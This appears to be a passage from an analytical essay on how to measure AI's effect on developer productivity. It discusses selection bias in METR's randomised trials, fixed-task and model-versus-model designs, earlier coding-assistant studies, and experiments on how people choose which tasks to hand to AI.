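*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., February 2026) reported on the repeat. Ten of the original 16 developers returned, and 47 new ones joined from a wider range of projects, some smaller and newer. The 57 developers worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 code repositories. METR kept the basic design but cut the pay to $50 an hour. By then many developers had moved to agents such as Claude Code and Codex.

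| | Early 2025 | Late 2025, returning developers | Late 2025, new developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 16 | 10 | 47 |
| Hourly pay | $150 | $50 | $50 |
| Change in time when developers could use AI | +19% | −18% | −4% |
| Confidence interval | +2% to +39% | −38% to +9% | −15% to +9% |
| Speed uplift | 0.84x | 1.22x | 1.04x |

Both late-2025 intervals include no change and extend to a 9% slowdown. The gap between returning and new developers is also small enough to be due to chance. If the gap is real, it is surprising, because Becker and colleagues had suspected that large, mature projects limited what AI could do in early 2025, and the new developers' projects were generally less mature.

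The apparent improvement from +19% to −18% in about a year comes from comparing 16 developers with the ten of them who returned. One developer from the early-2025 trial told METR they were torn about returning because "I really like using AI!" If the six who didn't return liked AI more than the ten who did, the improvement for the whole group could have been larger.

METR (2026) believes that AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but it bases this mainly on talking to participants and puts little weight on the trial's data. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) is less cautious and says the data suggest that recent models cause "material acceleration". The trial's numbers alone better support the more cautious view.

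### Tasks that developers kept out of the trial

In METR's late-2025 trial, 30% to 50% of the developers surveyed kept some tasks out. Randomisation cannot correct for this, because METR randomly assigns a task to a group only after a developer has submitted it. The comparison between the two groups is still fair, since both contain the same mix of work on average, but the result describes only the tasks developers were willing to submit.

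Suppose a better model doubles AI's original speed on each of the researcher's ten four-hour tasks. Together they would take her 40 hours by hand and 21.4 hours with AI, an uplift of 1.87x. AI does its best two tasks eight times and four times as fast as she does, in half an hour and one hour. She is unwilling to do either by hand, so she keeps both out of the trial. The other eight take 32 hours by hand and 19.9 hours with AI. If METR repeated the trial many times with those eight tasks, the average result would be 1.61x rather than 1.87x.

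METR's regression uses the logarithms of task times, which gives equal weight to the percentage change on every task instead of adding up hours. For the same week, it would give an uplift of 2.16x for all ten tasks and 1.70x for the eight she submitted. Withholding tasks lowers the estimated uplift more under this method because the tasks with the largest speed-ups contribute more to the average.

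METR expects the problem to grow as AI improves and developers' expectations rise. To see why, suppose the researcher keeps out of the trial any task that AI would do at least three times as fast, to avoid the risk of having to do it by hand.

| AI's speed on every task | True uplift for the week | Tasks she withholds | Uplift in the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.21x | 1 | 1.13x |
| Doubled | 1.87x | 3 | 1.51x |
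| Tripled | 2.80x | 5 | 2.01x |

The trial underestimates the uplift by 7% in the first row and 28% in the last. It could never show an uplift of 3x, because it includes no tasks that AI speeds up by that much. If the AI became six times as fast as the original, the developer would have no tasks left to submit.

### People who declined to take part

Selection also affects which developers take part. As more developers refused to do half their work without AI, METR found it harder to recruit participants and keep them in the trial.

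Suppose ten developers each have tasks that would take 40 hours by hand. AI gives eight of them an uplift of 1.1x and the other two, who are keen AI users, an uplift of 3x. If the two keen users decline to take part, the trial finds an uplift of 1.1x, while the uplift across all ten is 1.26x. METR thinks its trials are probably missing the most active adopters and that they may be the people of most interest. METR wants these trials to give warning of AI speeding up AI research, and AI company staff probably have more in common with the two keen users than with the other eight.

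There is little direct evidence that keen users gain the most, though it is plausible. In the early-2025 trial, only one developer seemed to have more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor, and that person was about 25% faster with AI. After publication, a second developer corrected the experience they had reported to Becker and colleagues, saying they had used Cursor for more than 100 hours. Including that developer's issues reduced the speedup for experienced users to about zero.

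The pay cut makes it harder to tell why people declined. METR paid by the hour, so a developer who had to do a task by hand was paid for the extra time. If a task took two hours by hand and one with AI, the extra hour paid $150 in the early-2025 trial and $50 in the late-2025 one. Someone who values a free hour at $100 would gain from working that hour at the higher rate but lose at the lower one, even if AI had not changed.

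Based on its interviews and surveys, METR believes that higher expectations of AI were the main reason for the extra selection and that lower pay contributed. METR changed the pay at the same time as the AI tools improved, so nobody can separate the two effects precisely, and the rise in refusals is poor evidence of how much the tools improved. People who left because of the pay may also just be busier or better paid, rather than the people who gain most from AI.

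### Tasks that developers left unfinished

Tasks can also drop out after random assignment, which is worse in one respect because the two groups are then no longer alike. Some developers in the late-2025 trial were less likely to finish tasks when they could not use AI.

Suppose the AI-allowed and AI-disallowed groups each contain four tasks that take 1, 2, 3 and 10 hours by hand, and AI halves each of those times. The average is four hours without AI and two hours with it, so the measured uplift should be 2x. If the developer abandons the ten-hour task in the AI-disallowed group, the average there falls to two hours, and AI seems to have made no difference.

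METR's regression should adjust for the long task missing from the AI-disallowed group in this example, since it compares tasks with similar forecasts. It would not adjust for tasks that developers abandoned because they turned out to be harder than forecast. If a developer in the AI-disallowed group abandoned a six-hour task they had expected to take two, it would be missing from the results, while its counterpart in the AI-allowed group might be finished and counted as a slow two-hour task.

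Attrition was a small problem in the early-2025 trial. Three developers failed to finish seven AI-disallowed issues, and four failed to finish six AI-allowed ones. The developers who finished all their issues were slowed down by 21%, close to the overall result. Developers also dropped 24 issues on purpose, 11 of them because they proved too hard. They said that whether they could use AI did not affect these decisions, and Becker and colleagues reached the same conclusion after reviewing the issues. METR's report on the late-2025 trial does not include a count of unfinished tasks, so their effect on the result is unclear.

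### Several agents at once

In the early-2025 trial, METR told developers to record only the time they actively spent on an issue. This works when a person does one thing at a time. By late 2025, some developers started an agent on one task and did unrelated work until it finished, and told METR they found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

Suppose a developer starts three agents on three AI-allowed issues, each an hour's work by hand, and all three are done an hour later. If she records an hour for each issue, the trial shows no speedup, although she did three hours' work in one. If she records 20 minutes for each, it shows a threefold speedup. The trial can also overstate the speedup if she works on an AI-disallowed issue while the agents run, because repeatedly stopping to check on them makes that issue take longer.

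METR judged this problem less severe than the people and tasks missing from the trial. But it may be the hardest problem to fix while the trial times one task at a time, because running several agents at once is one of the main ways agents could save a person time.

### Is the result a lower bound?

METR says its late-2025 estimate is likely a lower bound on AI's true effect on these developers. It also says selection seems to affect only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. The two claims are compatible, but the second needs closer examination.

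If the missing tasks make up a small share of the hours the work would take by hand, they cannot change the result much. Suppose they account for a fifth of those hours and AI saves 4% on the rest, as for the new developers. Even if AI did all the missing tasks instantly, the total saving would be 23%, an uplift of 1.30x.

But METR's survey counted the developers who withheld tasks, not the hours of work they withheld, and a small number of tasks can contain most of the hours. Suppose the developer who avoided 20-hour issues that AI could finish in two hours submits nine two-hour tasks and withholds one of those issues. The withheld issue is only one task in ten but makes up more than half of the hours by hand. If AI saves 4% of the time on the other nine, the trial shows an uplift of 1.04x. Over all ten tasks, AI cuts the work from 38 hours to about 19, an uplift of 1.97x.

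The 20-hour issue belongs in the calculation only if the developer would have done it without AI. Otherwise, it is not on the pre-AI task list and may be worth far less than 20 hours of the developer's time. METR similarly says that time differences in the trial may not match differences in value, because some developers reported that agents had changed the types of task they attempted. The trial could therefore understate speed uplift on the work that people do with AI while providing little evidence about value uplift.

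TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated a 6% speedup across the whole sample, and about 20% after a rough correction that assumed half of the tasks and developers were missing. TFD says that nothing can truly correct for data that nobody has, and chose values that lean towards high speedups. But the correction may still be too small for the keenest users, because it assumes that the missing cases resemble the high end of those METR observed. The largest estimated speedup for any developer was 25%, whereas cutting an issue from 20 hours to two saves 90%.

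The estimate could also be too high for two reasons. First, the interval around the −4% result reaches +9%, so the result would be compatible with a small slowdown even if nobody had withheld tasks. Second, developers withheld tasks based on how much they expected AI to help, and in early 2025 their expectations were badly wrong on average. If people withhold tasks that AI would not speed up, the missing tasks do not bias the result downwards. However, the expectations were somewhat informative, because developers in the early-2025 trial were slowed down less on issues where they forecast larger savings.

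Some developers also told METR that the quality of their finished work differed depending on whether they could use AI, for example in the code itself or the number of tests they wrote. METR does not report whether the work was better with or without AI. If developers wrote fewer tests when they could use AI, part of the time saved came from doing less work.

Becker and colleagues point out that people who use AI a lot may lose some of their skill at working without it. A trial would then find a larger uplift partly because developers had become slower at the AI-disallowed tasks. It would correctly measure how much they would lose if they suddenly lost access to AI, but it would overstate how much they had gained since they started using it.

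METR is probably right that the missing people and tasks lowered its estimate of time savings. Developers described staying out of the trial or withholding tasks, and the reasons they gave would all bias the estimate downward. But METR's claim that its estimate is a lower bound applies only to time spent on work they would have done anyway, and the trial gives no good way to tell how far the true figure is above the estimate.

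### What METR could do instead

METR listed several ways to keep measuring AI's effect on developers. Some, such as surveys, records of AI use and tests of agents working alone, do not involve such trials. The others change how the trial works, and each has a drawback.

METR could run shorter, more intense trials and possibly pay more. Someone who would not give up AI on half their work for months might agree to do it for a few days, and may be less likely to abandon tasks under closer supervision. If 800 tasks took two hours each, the average in early 2025, raising pay from $50 to $150 an hour would increase the bill from $80,000 to $240,000. A short trial also makes it easier for developers to postpone the tasks they want to do with AI until it is over, so METR would have to ask for everything they plan to do that week, including the work they would rather put off. A week is also too short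 for large projects.

Another option is to randomise people instead of tasks, so that each participant uses AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would then have no reason to sort tasks by how painful they would be to do by hand, because the assignment would cover all of them. This could also help when agents run in parallel, since METR could compare how much each person got done in a month without asking how long each task took, though it would need some way to compare the value of different work.

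METR says that randomising developers instead of tasks makes it harder to get a fair sample of people. A developer who will not do half their work without AI is unlikely to accept a 50% chance of doing all of it without AI. Those who do accept could still quit when they learn they are in the group without AI, and the two groups would then differ.

Randomising developers instead of tasks also makes the result much less precise. When METR randomises tasks, it can compare each developer's AI-allowed work with the same developer's AI-disallowed work, so differences in speed between developers matter little. Those differences become noise if METR randomises people. If about two thirds of developers had typical task times within a factor of 1.65 of the middle one, and METR split 57 developers into two groups, chance alone would often produce results anywhere from about 23% faster to 30% slower,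 even if AI had no effect. Measuring everyone's speed before the trial would reduce the noise, but it would take more of the developers' time and more of METR's money.

METR also suggested giving every developer the same task so that developers cannot withhold tasks, and has since tried a version of this in its pilot on a fixed research task.

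## Trials in which everyone gets the same task

In a fixed-task trial, the experimenter writes one task for all participants and randomly assigns them to work under different conditions. METR describes this as a return to a simpler design, and describes letting developers bring their own tasks as the novel part of its trials.

A shared task lets the experimenter compare results as well as times. If two developers fix different bugs, it is hard to say whose work was better. When everyone does the same task, the experimenter can set a standard and measure how long people take to reach it, or set a time limit and see how far they get.

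The drawback of giving everyone the same task is that the experimenter can't fairly test anyone on it twice, because people remember the solution. The experimenter has to compare different people, so differences in their skill add noise, as they would if METR randomised developers instead of tasks.

### Fable 5 against Opus 4.6

In METR's pilot of November 2026, people using Fable 5 to speed up the fine-tuning script needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which METR reports as a 1.8x speed-up. The result comes from a research note by METR's Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud. METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its research posts.

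The 1.8x figure measures how much sooner one group reached one particular result. If the script took 60 minutes at the start and people with Opus 4.6 cut it to 20 minutes in eight hours, people with Fable 5 would reach 20 minutes after 4.4 hours and have 3.6 hours left. They might then get the script down to 19 minutes if little room for improvement remained, or to eight if plenty remained. The speed-up is 1.8x in both cases, but the eight-minute script is far more useful.

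The speed-up could also depend on the target. Both models might find the easiest improvements within the first half hour, so a target of 40 minutes could show almost no difference between them.

METR counted only active human time, so a model that can work for longer unattended should do well on this measure. But someone who needs a script tonight cares about the total time until it is ready, including time when only the agent is working.

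Participants in the pilot could also choose which parts of the task to give the model. Speeding up a script involves many smaller jobs, such as finding the slow parts, trying changes and checking that training still works, and a participant who thought the model was bad at one of them could do it by hand. The 1.8x figure may therefore include some benefit from choosing well within the task, though none from choosing between tasks.

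### Comparing two models instead of AI with no AI

Everyone in the pilot could use AI, whereas having to work without it put developers off METR's late-2025 trial. Some people may still dislike spending a day with an older model, but they lose much less than someone who has to give up AI altogether.

*We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes the same comparison between one model and the next, partly because new tasks are easy to add when the experimenter doesn't have to find out how long each one takes to do by hand. The post estimates that 50 tasks of about an hour each would cost roughly $10,000 for every new model, and perhaps ten times as much with experts in a valuable field. At the lower rate, about $200 an hour, one person's eight hours in a trial like METR's would cost $1,600, so $10,000 would pay for about six people on a single task.

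The comparison doesn't measure total uplift, the speedup over working by hand. If Opus 4.6's uplift on this task is 0.7x, meaning it slows people down, then Fable 5's is 1.26x. If Opus 4.6's is 3x, Fable 5's is 5.4x. The pilot's result is consistent with either case, so it cannot show whether AI helps with this task a little or a lot.

In principle, researchers could get total uplift by multiplying a chain of comparisons, provided every comparison measures the time to reach the same result. For example, the speedup from working by hand to using Opus 4.6, multiplied by the speedup from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5, equals the speedup from working by hand to using Fable 5. If METR's next pilot compared Fable 5 with its successor and used what people achieve with Fable 5 in eight hours as the target, the target would be a faster script than before, and multiplying the two pilots' speedups would not give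 the exact total.

The chain also needs at least one comparison with people working without AI, and people refuse to take part in that comparison. An unaided person might never reach the target, in which case uplift at that target would have no finite value.

Old records of people working without AI could supply the missing comparison. The LessWrong post suggests finding tasks that people did by hand under timed conditions and that are not in the models' training data. It considers METR's time horizon tasks a good candidate, but warns that they are going out of date and that AI can now do them alone, so they show little about what a person adds. The alternative is to estimate how long a task would take without AI, which brings back the guesswork that trials are supposed to remove. The post's example is a basic JavaScript interpreter, which it estimates would have taken an engineer 80 hours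 in 2022 without AI.

### Trials of earlier coding assistants

Researchers could more easily find people willing to work without AI when fewer people relied on it. In late 2024, Borg, Hewett and colleagues ran a two-phase experiment, reported in *Echoes of AI* (2025), with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, with or without an AI assistant. The median time was 30.7% shorter with AI, a speedup of about 1.44x.

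The tools were assistants such as GitHub Copilot and Cursor, and the study largely predates agents that plan and carry out a whole job. Borg and colleagues suggest it may be one of the last studies with a large sample of developers whose work AI had not yet fundamentally changed.

The paper calls its first-phase results observational and uses the term "randomised controlled trial" only for the second phase. The people who used AI in the first phase may therefore have differed from the others in ways that affected their speed, so the 30.7% figure is weaker evidence than it would be under random assignment. Setting the task prevents people from choosing which work to submit, but researchers still need to randomly assign who gets the AI.

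Habitual AI users gained more, with an estimated speedup of 55.9%. That is an uplift of 2.27x if they took 55.9% less time, or 1.56x if they worked 55.9% faster. Either way, a trial that loses its habitual users will probably show a smaller gain, which supports METR's worry that its own trials are missing keen users.

The second phase tested whether code written with AI is harder for other developers to change later. Trials with set tasks usually miss this because they end when the participant hands in the code. Borg and colleagues randomly assigned new participants to extend the code from the first phase without using AI. Whether the original code had been written with AI made no significant difference to how long the extension took or to the quality of the resulting code. This is some evidence against the claim that AI only moves work to whoever maintains the code later. However, the study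 covered only one further change to one application, and it did not test longer-term risks, such as developers understanding less of their own code because they left more of the thinking to an assistant.

Borg and colleagues also review earlier trials that used set tasks.

| Trial | Participants | Set task | AI tool | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, 2023 | 95 freelance programmers | A web server in JavaScript | GitHub Copilot | 55.8% faster |
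| Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024 | About 100 people at ANZ Bank | Algorithm exercises in Python | GitHub Copilot | 42.3% faster |
| Paradis and colleagues, 2025 | 96 Google developers | A realistic job in C++ | Code completion, chat and an aid for pasting code | 21% faster |

Peng and colleagues' laboratory experiment, whose result conflicts with the slowdown found in METR's early-2025 study, came out of GitHub's research on its own product. GitHub used the experiment in marketing, and it has not appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. The Google result was not statistically significant once Paradis and colleagues accounted for developers' skill and familiarity with the task.

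The largest gain came from a task that programmers can do by writing code from scratch, and the smallest from the realistic task. Three trials are too few to show that the type of task caused the difference, because the participants and tools also varied. The group that gained most also differed between trials. At ANZ Bank, people less proficient in Python gained most, while at Google, senior developers gained more than junior ones.

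Some experimenters give each person several tasks so that they can compare the same person's work with and without AI. Weber and colleagues (2024) had 24 participants, only nine of them professional developers, do three Python tasks each, one with GitHub Copilot, one with a chatbot based on GPT-3 and one with ordinary web search. Participants met more of the requirements per minute with either AI tool than with web search. This design removes much of the noise from differences in skill, but it works only with short tasks.

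### How experimenters choose the task

The experimenter still has to choose the task, and needs one that fits the time available, makes sense without years of background, can be scored the same way for everyone, and is new to every participant. Each requirement affects the measured uplift.

Tasks that are easy to mark probably show more uplift. If a program can check the result, an agent can run the same check and keep trying until it passes. For example, an agent can time METR's script after every change. A researcher deciding which experiment to run next has no such check.

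Self-contained tasks also tend to favour AI, because the instructions and code contain nearly everything the AI needs. METR's early-2025 trial tested the opposite situation, in which developers worked on large projects they knew well.

Unfamiliar tasks can raise or lower the uplift from AI. People are slower at unfamiliar work, which leaves AI more time to save, and the early-2025 trial gave some evidence of this. But someone who knows a project can give the AI better instructions and notice sooner when it goes wrong. Participants may also lack the tools and saved instructions they have built up in their usual work.

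Short tasks can make AI look less useful than it is, because explaining the job and checking the answer take up a larger share of the total time. If those steps take ten minutes and AI does the job itself five times as fast as a person, a half-hour job takes 16 minutes, an uplift of 1.9x. A five-hour job takes 70 minutes, an uplift of 4.3x. But agents tend to fail more often on long jobs, and a trial with short tasks leaves out the time people lose when that happens.

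Choosing tasks that are easy to check could make a trial greatly overstate uplift. The researcher with ten four-hour tasks has an uplift of 1.21x for the week. If only the three tasks where AI helps her most are easy to mark, and the experimenter sets those three, they take 5.67 hours instead of 12 and the trial shows 2.12x, even though nobody refused to take part or withheld anything.

Better models would not remove this error. If AI became three times as fast on every task, the speedup would be 6.35x on the set tasks and 2.80x over her week. She would hand over more of her tasks as AI improved, but an experimenter who needs checkable tasks would keep setting the same three.

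Comparing two models cancels some of this error. If a new model doubles AI's speed on all ten tasks, comparing the models on the three checkable ones gives a factor of two, as would comparing them on any of the others. Error remains when models improve faster on some tasks than on others. This is likely, according to the LessWrong post, because AI companies have strong incentives to train the next model on work that is clearly defined, easy to check and commercially valuable, and an experimenter would pick the same kind of task.

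If a new model doubled AI's speed on the three checkable tasks but raised it by only 20% on the other seven, a comparison using only the checkable tasks would show a 2x gain. The researcher's week, with AI used only where it helps, would fall from 33 hours to 28.6, so she would get about 15% more done. The post suggests that researchers might measure this bias and correct for it, but does not explain how. One way would be to compare the two models on a few tasks that are expensive to mark, have experts judge the results, and see whether the gain is smaller.

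Assigned tasks can also understate uplift. An experimenter might pick a task that AI does badly, and participants cannot swap it for work where AI would help more. They can ignore the AI if the rules allow, but then the trial shows an uplift of about 1x and misses what they would have gained by choosing other tasks.

Set tasks also go out of date. According to the post, engineers spent a lot of time building basic React components (parts of a web page's interface) by hand until Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 largely automated that work. A trial that kept using those components would show a huge uplift on work that now takes up little of anyone's day. If the experimenter switches to tasks that engineers do now, the new result can't be compared with the old one. Economists face the same choice between an old and a new basket of goods when they measure price changes, but in a trial the experimenter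 also chooses what goes in the basket.

### One task and a research job

Adding participants to a single-task trial gives a more precise estimate of the effect on that task, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be on other tasks. METR's 1.8x result comes from making one script run faster. Fable 5 might help much less with designing an experiment, or much more with writing the script in the first place.

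Even trials with many tasks may not generalise well. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis of METR's early-2025 trial posted on LessWrong, estimates what repeated trials might find if the effect of AI varied between them as much as effects vary between trials in medicine and economics. The 95% range ran from 55% less time with AI to 193% more. The post put the probability of a slowdown at between 66% and 79%, and concluded that the trial was compatible with large effects in either direction. The range assumes that AI trials vary as much as medical and economic ones, which nobody has tested. But METR's trial covered 246 issues from the developers' own work, whereas a trial with only one task can't be used to estimate how much the effect varies between tasks.

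The obvious remedy is to set more tasks. The LessWrong proposal would have researchers prepare about 50 new ones every few months. This would show which types of work AI speeds up most, and the results could then be weighted by how much time people spend on each type. But the weighting can only cover types of work included in the tasks. If strategic decisions take up a third of a researcher's week and none of the 50 tasks involves one, the trial can't show how much AI speeds up that third. Drawing tasks at random from real working weeks would include such decisions, but the experimenter would then need a way to grade them.

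## Experiments on how well people choose

People who use AI only where it saves time cannot be slower for having access to it. The developers in METR's early-2025 trial were free to ignore AI, yet they took 19% longer when they could use it. Unless that result was due to chance, they must have used AI on work that it slowed down, either because they misjudged how much it would help or because they wanted something other than speed.

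The better people choose which tasks to hand over, the more they also inflate the average over those tasks. If they chose at random, the average would need no correction.

### Bad bets and other motives

Nobody knows in advance how an attempt with AI will go. One developer in the early-2025 trial spent at least an hour trying to solve an issue with AI, then threw the code away and did the work by hand. People who judge the odds correctly can lose time on some attempts without being slower on average. Suppose AI saves an hour on 60% of one kind of issue and wastes an hour on the other 40%. A developer who always tries it saves an average of 12 minutes per issue. If AI saves the hour on only 30% of those issues, but she still believes the figure is 60% and keeps using it, she loses an average of 24 minutes per issue.

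The developers tried AI on most of the issues where it was allowed. In the 44 recordings of AI-allowed work that Becker and colleagues analysed in detail, developers went without AI only 16.4% of the time, not counting automatic code completion. If the issues without AI took as long as they would have in the AI-disallowed group, the slowdown on the other issues was about 23%.

Some developers had reasons other than speed for using AI. One said that working with AI felt like less effort, and 69% kept using the Cursor editor after the trial. Becker and colleagues think it unlikely that mistaken beliefs about speed fully explain the continued use. Several developers also said that being in an experiment had led them to overuse AI. Those who described themselves as experimenting, or as using AI as much as possible, slowed down more than those who used it as normal, but the trial was too small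 to show a clear difference.

Developers may also have done more work when they were allowed to use AI. They wrote 47% more code per forecast hour on those issues, although the difference could be due to chance and longer code is not necessarily better. If some of the extra time went into extra work, the slowdown is weaker evidence that they chose badly.

An overall speedup would not show that people choose tasks well, because someone could give AI several unsuitable tasks and still save time if it helps enough with the others.

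### Simple tasks with a chatbot

*The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied the general public on very short tasks, whereas Becker and colleagues studied experts on long ones. Its three experiments had 2,691 participants in total, all American adults recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. The 24 tasks each took less than five minutes and included adding numbers, finding a spelling mistake and writing a thank-you note. Half were easy, and the other half were harder versions of the same tasks. The AI was a chatbot just below the answer box, running GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model.

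In one experiment, 600 people forecast how long the tasks would take them alone and with AI. The researchers randomly assigned another 1,001 people to do the tasks either alone or with the chatbot. Those assigned to the chatbot had to use it at least once per task.

| Average time per task | Alone | With AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 99.0 s | 43.3 s | 55.7 s |
| Actual | 93.7 s | 86.2 s | 7.5 s |
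| Actual, easy versions | 60.2 s | 70.2 s | −10.0 s |
| Actual, harder versions | about 127 s | about 102 s | about 25 s |

The last row follows from the two above it if people did easy and harder versions equally often. The overall saving of 7.5 seconds was not statistically significant. People accurately forecast their own speed, but the tasks took about twice as long with AI as they expected. Writing the prompt took 48.7 seconds on average, longer than reading and using the answer.

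The same team found a similar pattern in a smaller study, *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). In it, 401 people forecast how long tasks would take and 836 people did the tasks, with the researchers again deciding who used GPT-4o. People expected AI to save 68.5 seconds per task. It made no measurable difference overall, although it saved 26 seconds on the harder tasks. On a logic puzzle, people expected AI to save over two minutes, but those who used it took almost two minutes longer, partly because the chatbot's answers were long and hard to follow.

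AI did make the tasks feel easier. In the smaller study, it reduced people's ratings of their own effort by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale. Yu and colleagues suggest that people mistake an easier task for a quicker one, which would help explain why developers believed AI had sped them up.

Both studies compared only acceptable answers, and the researchers discarded slightly more answers from people working alone than from people using AI (4.7% against 2.3% in the larger study). AI may therefore have improved accuracy a little, which the times don't show. The participants also had little reason to hurry. The results are good evidence that people misjudge AI on small jobs, but we can infer little from them about an engineer deciding whether to give an agent a day's work.

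### What people chose when they could choose

In another experiment from the larger study, 498 people each did four tasks and could use the chatbot or ignore it. They used it on 57% of the harder tasks, where it saved time, and on 38% of the easy ones, where it usually slowed them down. For example, more than a fifth of participants asked it which day comes two days after Monday.

Combining those rates with the times in the table gives a rough estimate of the selection effect.

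| Tasks done with AI | Speed uplift on those tasks |
|---|---|
| All of them | 1.09x |
| 57% of the harder ones and 38% of the easy ones | 1.12x |
| Only the harder ones | 1.24x |

People's actual choices inflate the average by about 3%. If they had used AI on only the harder tasks, the inflation would be about 14%. The estimate assumes that, within each difficulty level, people's choices didn't depend on how much AI would help them personally. Some participants used AI because they couldn't think of an answer, so the true inflation was probably somewhat larger.

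Many participants made the same choice for every task. Of all participants, 17.5% used AI on all four, which rules out a selection effect among their tasks, and 20.7% never used it.

Yu and colleagues also found that the overall rate of AI use was 47%, while a separate group said they would prefer to use AI for 33% of the tasks. They conclude that people underestimate how often they use AI. But the separate group was asked what they would prefer, not what they would do, and the people doing the tasks had a chatbot in front of them. One participant in a later experiment wrote, "I used AI because it was there."

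The same experiment found no time saving among people who chose to use AI, but this is weak evidence that AI doesn't save time. People who found a task difficult were probably more likely to use AI on it, and they would have been slow without it too. The random assignment in the forecasting experiment avoids this problem.

### Developers' forecasts

Developers seem to be better at judging which tasks suit AI than at judging how much time it will save. In METR's early-2025 trial, AI slowed developers down less on issues where they expected it to save more time. It did not slow them down on the third of issues with the highest forecasts, where they expected it to cut their time by at least 33%. They ranked the issues roughly correctly but overestimated the saving on all of them.

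TFD found a similar pattern in the data from METR's late-2025 trial. The estimated speedup was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the others. Developers made these predictions before METR randomly assigned the tasks, so hindsight could not have influenced them. The agreement between the two trials is some evidence that people select tasks based on how much AI actually helps.

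The size of the difference is very uncertain. TFD did not report confidence intervals. METR's intervals for the late-2025 trial were wide, and a comparison between two groups of tasks is usually less precise than an estimate for all of them. TFD also chose the one-hour threshold after the raw difference in predicted times gave odd results, and deliberately favoured thresholds that produced larger differences, so another threshold might show a smaller gap.

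The threshold also mixes up a task's length with its suitability for AI, because AI can only save an hour on a task that takes more than an hour. A ten-hour issue that a developer expects to finish in nine hours with AI passes the threshold, while a 50-minute issue that she expects to finish in five minutes does not. The 12% may partly reflect AI's effect on long tasks rather than developers' ability to spot suitable ones.

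However, the data may understate how well developers choose, because they kept some of the most promising tasks out of the trial. If AI would have helped a great deal with those tasks, including them would have widened the gap between high-forecast and low-forecast work.

A 12% speedup is still much smaller than the developers predicted. Suppose a developer expects an issue to take three hours without AI and two with it. If AI cuts the time by 12%, it saves about 22 minutes rather than an hour. The tasks that developers withheld were probably better suited to AI than the ones they submitted, but the developers may have greatly overestimated the savings.

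### Why experts keep some tasks

In surveys, developers say that speed is only part of how they decide whether to use AI. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 59% reported working without a coding agent when they could do the task faster or more easily themselves, and 38% when guiding and correcting the agent would take more effort than doing the work. But 51% did so when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill, which could easily apply to a task that AI would do well.

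*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) combined observations of 13 developers with a survey of 99, all with at least three years' professional experience. The developers found agents useful for straightforward and repetitive work but did not use them for core business logic or complex tasks. This fits the idea that experts hand over the tasks AI does best, but it does not show that they judged correctly, because nobody measured how long the tasks they kept would have taken with an agent. Agents have improved a great deal since then.

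*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) cites earlier research in which people's trust in AI was one of the main influences on what they delegated. But workers who trust an agent might still keep a task because it is meaningful to them, a mistake would be serious, or they want the work to be their own.

If people keep tasks for reasons unrelated to AI's abilities, the selection effect weakens. For example, if an engineer keeps an easy task for practice when AI could have sped it up a lot, the average speedup on the tasks she hands over is lower than if she had chosen purely for speed.

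### Delegation experiments

Controlled experiments help separate what people believe about AI from how they use it. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants chose whether to delegate decisions about grammar, travel and images to an AI. Those who believed more strongly that the AI would be correct were much more likely to delegate. The link was weaker for images, probably because people delegated most of those decisions anyway. People who generally trusted automation delegated more, but knowledge of AI had no reliable effect.

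People tend to act on their beliefs about what a model can do, so how well they choose depends on whether those beliefs are accurate. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 19,000 examples of people judging where else a model would succeed after seeing what it got right or wrong. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks. When the stakes were high, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them.

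The success rate on the tasks people hand to a model can fall as the model improves. This could happen if a strong model's good answers lead people to trust it with questions it will get wrong, while a weak model's obvious mistakes make them cautious. Suppose people give a weak model ten questions and it gets nine right, then give a better model 50 questions and it gets 40 right. The success rate falls from 90% to 80%, although the better model answers 31 more questions correctly.

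Professionals also make mistakes about when to rely on AI. *Verified, not generated* (2026) describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which consultants with AI were less likely than those without it to reach the correct answer on a task outside the model's abilities. The consultants could decide how much to rely on the AI, but they did not choose the task. Few controlled experiments seem to let experts choose between doing their work themselves and handing it to an agent, and METR's trials may be the closest substitute.

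### Does experience sharpen choice?

There is little sign that using AI more makes people better at choosing when to use it. In METR's early-2025 trial, the slowdown stayed similar after Becker and colleagues excluded each developer's first eight AI-allowed issues. The slowdown also didn't clearly shrink over the first 50 hours of using Cursor, and too few developers had more experience than that to tell what happens later.

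In the smaller chatbot study, frequent users of AI overestimated its time savings about as much as everyone else. The larger study tested the effect of recent use directly. Yu and colleagues had 592 people start by doing two tasks with AI, doing two tasks alone, or filling in a personality questionnaire. Everyone then did two easy tasks, with the option of using AI. Those who started with AI used it on 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who started alone.

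People who started alone later used AI no less than people who filled in the questionnaire, so the gap seems to come from using AI rather than from working without it. People who had started with AI were also less likely to agree that the easy tasks were faster to do alone. Yu and colleagues warn that the effect could be inertia, since they measured it immediately afterwards, and some participants said they used the chatbot because they had already been using it. Participants had also used AI for only a few minutes, so the effect of months of use can't be determined from this experiment.

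Learning which tasks to give AI is difficult because a developer who finishes an issue with AI never finds out how long it would have taken by hand. Large differences are easier to notice, so people may choose better when AI cuts a task from a week to an hour than when it saves or wastes 20 minutes.

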